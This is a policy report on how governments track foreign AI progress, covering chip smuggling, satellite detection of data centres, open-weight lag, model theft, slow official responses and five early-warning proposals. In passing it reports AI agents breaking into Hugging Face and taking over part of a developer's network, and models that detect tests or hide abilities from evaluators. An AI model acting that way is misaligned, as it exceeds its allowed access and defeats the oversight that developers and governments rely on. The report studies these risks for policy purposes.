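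Smuggling makes the count less reliable. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many were smuggled in anyway, using court cases and press investigations of chips that left legal supply chains, and evidence from China's grey market. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI thought it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

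By Epoch AI's figures, an official who counted only legal imports and Chinese-made chips would have estimated China's total at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The real total was probably 1.2 to 2.3 times that.

Trade and procurement records can identify individual buyers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. That is a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of documents in which the Chinese military advertised for AI products. They show that it is buying American chips and models trained on American chips. American authorities have also hidden location trackers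 in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. American rules generally let them rent computing power from data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this rented capacity. Some also have foreign subsidiaries that can buy chips. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, said it was unclear how many chips had reached Chinese firms this way. Even with a perfect count, governments could work out only what a developer could attempt, and would still not know what it was training.

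### Data centres from above

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are easy to find in satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out the size at which detection begins to fail if nobody is hiding the site.

| Size in H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
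|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Mostly |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | With difficulty |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10,000-chip limit is based on one study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites.

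DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, well below this limit. Leading developers use far larger clusters, so a government would probably notice one being built for a frontier project. It could easily miss a company that trained a nearly as capable model on far fewer chips.

A government that finds a data centre may still not know what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, although infrared images may show whether a site is running. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI maps large data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents, but acknowledges that even a perfect analysis may not show who is using one. Developers often rent space from other companies, sometimes under secret agreements.

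Electricity records have similar limits. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws a steady 10 megawatts, but so do many ordinary data centres and some cryptocurrency mines. The records also belong to the local power company, which is unlikely to share them with a foreign government.

### Hiring, papers and silence

Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing, according to *The Closing Window*. Hiring is a weaker clue when a company trains its own talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his team was mostly recent graduates and young researchers from Chinese universities. Foreign agencies had little reason to track where such people went to work. If AI systems take over more of the research, hiring will reveal even less.

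Published papers show which methods a developer is working on, and a sudden lack of papers can show that it has something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they were probably working on a bomb.

Flyorov's method would produce many false alarms today, because AI companies also keep secrets from their competitors. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

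### Tests of released models

Testing a model is the only one of these methods that directly shows what it can do. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's models were also much more likely to obey malicious instructions.

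Such tests can correct both panic and complacency about a rival, but they come late. DeepSeek had released V3.1, the newest of the three models, about six weeks before CAISI published its results, so anyone could have downloaded it by then. A foreign developer also doesn't have to release its best work. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that the Chinese might well "have things privately that are really, really good".

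### The chance of finding a secret project

Public estimates of this chance are scarce and rough. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability, but they conclude that if a state hides its facilities, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. They could not identify the owners of about a million chips worldwide, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

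The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a future agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that, if China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median in that scenario was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The group says its members' intuitions differed a good deal.

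That estimate assumes a treaty that the United States enforces competently. Without a treaty, a large Chinese project would break no agreement, so China would have less reason to hide it, but foreign inspectors would have no right to visit.

Several imperfect methods can work better together. Suppose satellite images, chip records and informants each have a 40% chance of exposing a project, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

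$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 \approx 78\%.$$

A competent state would try to defeat all of them at once, so the real figure would be lower than this calculation suggests.

A secret data centre is easiest to find while it is being built. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a large data centre on the seabed could stay completely hidden once it was running. Analysts watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would have a much better chance of detecting it during construction or repairs. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and builders could disguise them as mines. A government that finds a site during construction may have a year or more before the first model is ready. Otherwise, it may get no warning until someone uses the model.

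### The gap before a capability spreads

A government that misses a foreign project may still know what the resulting model will be able to do, because an American company has probably built something similar already. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improvements in chips and training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can get better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others follow.

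There are exceptions. Some specialised models need little computing power, including biological ones that could help a weapons programme. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, a language model from the same period. A smaller group could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. A large developer's tests may also miss a capability, which can then spread without warning.

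In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The paper was a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely.

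Toner thinks this would fail because the same capability keeps getting cheaper. If bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Officials would do better to use the buffer to teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, build new defensive tools or stockpile protective equipment.

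A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or recognising earlier that it is coming. A coming capability is not always easy to recognise. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, that year's models gave novices no significant advantage.

Toner also accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The idea applies mainly to misuse. It offers little protection against a frontier model that escapes its developer's control, because the harm could come before any copies exist.

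### How long the gap is now

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. *Beyond the Binary: A nuanced path for open-weight advanced AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. The table adds the newer measurements from UK AISI and Epoch AI.

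| Period | Measured by | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 6 to 12 months |
| Most of 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

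The lag has shrunk since 2024, though perhaps not in recent months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), published in October, also finds a narrow gap and no sign that closed models are pulling away.

These figures are a reasonable guide to Chinese progress as long as Chinese companies release their best models. Axios reported that in June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run.

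The gap can be much smaller in some subjects. The open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well.

Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so a measured lag always describes the past. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened cyber range, and no open-weight model is known to have done so. If the latest cyber lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight equivalent will arrive in March or April 2027, three to five months from now. This projection is crude, but it falls within the period that Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave for such a model.

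### When small groups can afford it

If nobody released or stole a dangerous model, others would have to train their own, and the time until they could afford to would depend on how quickly the cost fell. If the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a fall by a factor of $F$ takes

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r} \text{ years}.$$

If the first model with a capability costs $100 million to train and a criminal group could afford $1 million, the cost would have to fall a hundredfold before the group could train a model with that capability.

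| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | If chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The range from threefold to sixtyfold comes from *The Closing Window*, which cites Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). The low end matches Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. The tenfold row is a middle case for illustration. These estimates cover only computation, so the last column adds Pilz and colleagues' figure for hardware, which is that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years.

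A government with four years to prepare could replace much of the old software in hospitals, but with only one year it would have to choose which hospitals to protect first. Nobody knows the rate well enough to say which timeline is realistic.

Open-weight models have caught up much sooner than this because their developers have more than a hundredth of the leaders' resources. Over six months, the computation needed falls by a factor of only 1.7 at the slowest rate in the table and 7.7 at the fastest, but a well-funded rival can supply what is still required. Once that rival releases its model, others can use it without paying for training. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few.

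### Faster than the agencies expected

In June 2026, the week of the Five Eyes statement on AI and cyberattacks, officials told Axios that China and Japan had come closer to the American AI frontier, and sooner, than intelligence agencies had expected. Axios did not say what the agencies had forecast, so outsiders can't judge how large the mistake was.

The Japanese example was Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that passes work between publicly available models, including American ones. Sakana said the system could reach the level of Claude Mythos. Even if that claim was optimistic, an agency watching for large Japanese data centres could have missed this approach, because it does not require training a new frontier model.

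Developers can also catch up by training a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to distill Claude through millions of exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also has the account records, so it may well detect distillation before any government does. Holding back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps most rivals from distilling it and may lengthen the buffer.

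### Theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters does not have to wait for training to become cheaper. The parameters of the largest open-weight models fill about one terabyte and take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief who used a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would finish in about nine days. In the water utilities example, the government had 120 days before equally capable models became widely available. If spies began copying the first model on day 10, the government would have at most another nine days before they could use it, and might not know about the theft.

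Companies can be slow to notice an insider. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. The Cipher Brief reports that one start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer within weeks of the first thefts, and that Ding founded another a year later. Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The stolen files did not include a finished model, but someone with similar access to one could have closed the whole gap before the company raised an alarm.

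Protecting a model from a determined foreign state would take unprecedented security, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which compares the task to wartime secrecy at Los Alamos, where Soviet spies still got through. A company also can't prove that no copies of a stolen model remain, because ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines.

Semafor reported in June 2026 that American officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Access is less serious than theft of the parameters, because Anthropic can close an account and review its activity. But if the officials were right, the group could use the model while many of the hospitals and water plants that the restricted release was meant to protect were still waiting for it.

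A state that steals a model may keep it for its own spies, in which case ordinary criminals would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Defenders would still have some of the buffer against criminals but none against the state, and they would need to know about the theft to decide which systems to protect first.

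## Do governments act in time when they are warned?

In 2026 governments held meetings or issued orders within days of AI warnings. They took months to set up new systems, and they were already behind on repairing software.

A government acts on a warning only if five conditions are met. The information has to reach an official who can use it, and that official has to believe it. The government needs legal authority to act, someone has to choose a measure, and someone has to carry it out. If each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 33% of warnings ($0.8^5$) would lead to action.

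### Where warnings stall

OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face attack apparently never reached an official. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* and found several reasons why people withhold such information. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and outside researchers had no obvious office to report to. Some findings were also legally risky to obtain. For example, a tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties for receiving them.

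Other warnings are disbelieved, like Anthropic's first briefings on Mythos, which one official attributed to fear tactics. Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, gives older examples in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals, and several studies predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. Easterly argues that acting before a danger is certain looks costly or alarmist. Disbelief was probably no longer the main obstacle to action on AI-enabled hacking by late June 2026, when the Five Eyes agencies issued a joint statement that Democracy Now!'s *“Five Eyes” Intelligence Alliance Warns AI Models Pose Huge Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) called rare.

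An official who believes a warning may still have no clear power to act on it. Congress has passed no law for holding back a dangerous AI model, so officials have relied on powers from other laws. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, counts two such attempts to restrict frontier models: the Pentagon's supply chain label for Anthropic, and the export controls that shut down Fable 5. Such attempts can fail in court. The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled the Pentagon's label unlawful. The judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models, but suspended the ruling for a week so that the government could appeal.

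Two bills would give the government clearer powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security issue emergency orders and fine companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary early access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency. In August, Lieu's office noted in an article that none of the federal bills on these dangers had yet made companies accountable.

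Choosing a measure takes time even when officials agree that they should act. Semafor reported that in May the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's response to AI hacking and asked it for a national coordination plan by July. According to Easterly's *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (2026), President Trump delayed the early access order for 12 days, voicing concern that it would hamstring companies.

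The measure has been even harder to carry out. The order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration named Gold Eagle. The White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Participation is voluntary, and the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that Congress had authorised the main legal protections for sharing such information only until 30 September.

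Faegre Drinker reports that by mid-August the programme had shrunk to a sorting tool for CISA's existing reporting platform. The tool checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

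Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that coordination does not supply the engineers to fix the flaws. He said federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws on a government list of more than 1,600 that attackers had exploited.

Top American officials knew about Mythos Preview by 29 March at the latest. The table counts the days from then.

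| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after 29 March |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs | 7 April | 9 |
| Trump signs the order | 2 June | 65 |
| The White House announces Gold Eagle | 14 July | 107 |
| CISA announces the sorting tool | 14 August | 138 |

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. The sorting tool arrived about a week into that period and did not itself fix any flaws. Anthropic's partners had been finding and fixing flaws since April, so defenders as a whole did better than these dates suggest.

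Governments can act much faster when the authority and the measure already exist. Ortega (2025) notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that aviation officials closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. However, neither measure involved slow repairs to old software.

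### When most alarms are false

A government that prepares to act at once also needs to know how often its alarms will be right. Suppose that 2 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a testing process catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the other 98. On average it will raise 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 9.8} \approx 16\%,$$

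or about one in six. The process is fairly accurate, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

It would be foolish to ignore such an alarm. A model that the process has flagged is almost 70 times as likely to be dangerous as one it has cleared. Whether the government should respond automatically depends on how much damage the response does when the alarm is false. If $B$ is the harm that the response prevents when the alarm is right, and $C$ is the damage it does when the alarm is wrong, the response is worthwhile on average when

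$$1.8B > 9.8C, \quad\text{or}\quad B > 5.4C.$$

A one-week delay for more tests would set the developers of harmless models back 9.8 weeks in total, while a three-month ban would set them back about 29 months. Automatic responses should therefore usually cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as tightening security around the model, alerting the responsible agency and ordering another test. Officials can save drastic measures for confirmed alarms, although a one-in-six chance that a model could help to start a pandemic may justify an immediate ban. Officials forced Fable 5 offline before tests suggested that the problem was minor.

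A second test makes alarms much more reliable. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| When the alarm goes off | Dangerous models flagged (of 2) | Harmless models flagged (of 98) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test finds danger | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Both tests find danger | 1.62 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Either test finds danger | 1.98 | 18.6 | 10% |

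Requiring both tests to agree raises the share of alarms that are correct from 16% to 62%, but also the share of dangerous models that go undetected, from 10% to 19%. Running the second test also shortens the lead time. A government could combine the rules, taking minor precautions when either test finds danger and drastic ones only when both do.

The improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. If both use the same simulated network, a harmless model that looks dangerous in one will probably look dangerous in the other, and a model that hides an ability in one may also hide it in the other. If the second test cleared only half of the false alarms, instead of nine-tenths, about 25% of the confirmed alarms would be right. A second test is therefore most useful when a different body runs it using a different method.

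The share of alarms that are correct also changes as models improve. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, the original process would give 18 true alarms and 8 false ones, so 69% of the alarms would be correct. Officials who had learned to discount alarms after years of false ones would then be dismissing mostly true alarms.

### Five proposals

#### A clearinghouse for capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues want anyone who finds a dangerous ability in a model to report it to one coordinating office in the American government. That includes developers, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. The office would sort the reports and pass serious ones to the agencies that could respond, such as CISA for hacking and the health department for biological weapons. Gold Eagle is also a clearinghouse, but it collects reports of software flaws rather than of model abilities.

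In the team's example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council, the company tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Open-weight models catch up quickly in cyber capabilities, so defenders today might have much less than a year.

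*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimated that the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap, but the number of reports would be hard to control, since companies might report everything for fear of being punished for silence, or as little as possible for fear of regulators. The team also found no agency clearly responsible for a model that deceives people or acts on its own, so the office might have nowhere to send a report about one. The paper covers only American companies and agencies, and leaves other countries' reporting systems to later work.

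#### A legal duty to report incidents

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate the emergency response and investigate the incident with access to the model and its records. It could also require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

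Staff could compare an event with the company's written claims, which is easier than guessing whether it might lead to a disaster. The definition also covers near misses, as the rules for nuclear power do. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a containment structure had stopped working for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

The rule would reward developers for claiming as little as possible, because a claim they never made can't be weakened. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each document before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would bring the scheme closer to the licensing that Executive Order 14409 rules out. The scheme's biggest weakness as a source of advance warning is that it applies only after public release, though Ortega says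 developers could in principle write such documents for internal models too.

#### Safety buffers borrowed from banking

Mehta's system for internal models has two layers. One is the clearinghouse described earlier, with specialist groups that agree in advance how to respond. The other adapts Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. Developers would report three numbers for each internal model. Worse numbers would bring stricter controls, such as cutting the model off from networks, limiting its tools or bringing in independent auditors.

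The main number estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{Effective Compute-at-Risk} = C \times A \times R$$

$C$ is the effective computing power used in training, $A$ is how independently the model can act, and $R$ is how many systems and people it can affect. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1. If a company connects a model to ten times as many systems, the score rises tenfold and the controls tighten, even though the model has not changed.

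Another number counts hours of safety testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing by fully independent testers with only customer access to the model would count as 100 hours. The last number measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly.

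Banks have found ways to improve their risk figures without reducing their risk, and AI companies would have the same incentive. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit this. But a bank supervisor can check a bank's accounts, whereas the score for safe behaviour would depend on tests that models can increasingly detect. Mehta concedes that the numbers might give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are, and wants to try them out in exercises first.

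#### A weekly council

Easterly proposes that the federal government convene a weekly council of technical leaders from the frontier companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. A classified assessment, with the evidence for and against, would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president. The council would need no new agency or law.

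Giving one official a weekly deadline could shorten the time it takes to choose a measure. But a week can be too long, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six days after the second alert. A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week will raise many false alarms, so its first responses would have to be mild.

Without a new law, companies would decide what to tell the council. Easterly points out that rival companies shared sensitive threat information through a similar programme at CISA, but they may be less willing to report their own mistakes.

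#### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose a planning exercise rather than a new reporting system. Officials would write varied crisis scenarios and then rate each action a government might need to take, such as containing a running model. The ratings would cover whether the scenario called for the action, whether the state could take it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The team's own 28 scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biology and hacking.

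In the team's small trial, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a gap in one could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities a government might adopt. The team recommends two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts with companies and allies would work in an emergency.

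The method sets no dates, so a finance ministry could accept the whole list and postpone acting on it every year. The choice of scenarios can also skew the results. When the United States drew up a similar list in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

#### How they would handle two warnings

The table shows how the proposals would apply to a worrying test result before release, and to agents taking over part of a developer's network, as happened at OpenAI.

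| Proposal | Worrying test result | Agents take over part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Reported | Reported if the developer sees it as evidence of a dangerous ability |
| Incident duty | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two-layer system | Reported | Reported |
| Weekly council | Discussed if the company volunteers it | Discussed if the company volunteers it, up to a week later |
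| Capability planning | No report, but an agency has prepared | No report, but an agency has prepared |

Mehta's system covers both cases, at least among companies that take part. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting duties depend on a recipient who can trace the danger, contain it and repair the damage. The most useful combination would probably be Mehta's reports on internal models and an agency that has prepared to receive them. The buffer scores could wait until someone shows that they measure something real.

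### Acting before the warning comes

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may get no clear warning before they lose the ability to restrain AI. To stop dangerous training, a government would need to know where the world's AI chips were and what people were doing with them, and other countries would have to accept the same checks. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraining AI harder or impossible, such as the spread of untracked chips and growing dependence on AI. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of cheaper training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

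None of these developments has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training what abilities a model will have. Nor can anyone reliably measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might therefore recognize that point only after passing it, so Barnett wants them to act early to keep the option of restraint open, even if they never use it.

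The proposed measures are much milder than halting AI. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to confirm their location in order to work, and limit the spread of chipmaking equipment. They would also fund research on monitoring and make companies report dangerous capabilities. Rival governments, above all the United States and China, would exchange information. Barnett expects the costs to be relatively small.

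Acting early on weak evidence also has drawbacks. Barnett would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power instead. This would make chips easier to track but leave universities and small firms more dependent on a few large cloud companies. New powers can outlast the officials who introduced them. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reporting to spy on companies or punish those that fell out of favour, and the court ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. If the danger does not appear, officials may also find it harder to win support next time.

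Many governments reject early regulation on principle. According to Faegre Drinker, the G20 countries unanimously endorsed the American "Carolina Principles" in September 2026. These non-binding principles reserve new rules for AI problems that existing laws cannot handle.

Barnett's argument also makes it hard to say when a precaution is too early. If no evidence can show that the point of no return is far away, the same reasoning would have supported restrictions in 2019, when OpenAI held back the harmless GPT-2, and tighter ones every year after.

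How much the precaution costs decides a good deal of this dispute. Let $V$ be the value of being able to restrain AI later, $h$ the chance each year of losing that ability unnoticed, and $c$ the yearly cost of a measure that would prevent the loss. The measure is worthwhile when

$$hV > c.$$

If $V$ is $1 trillion, a chip-tracking programme that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if $h$ is above 0.1%, and a near-halt that costs $500 billion a year is worthwhile only if $h$ is above 50%. Each threshold doubles if the measure works only half the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Barnett's argument can justify cheap precautions on little evidence, while a halt would need much stronger evidence. A government can also stop tracking chips if the danger fades, but it would struggle to find chips that had spread to thousands of unrecorded buyers.
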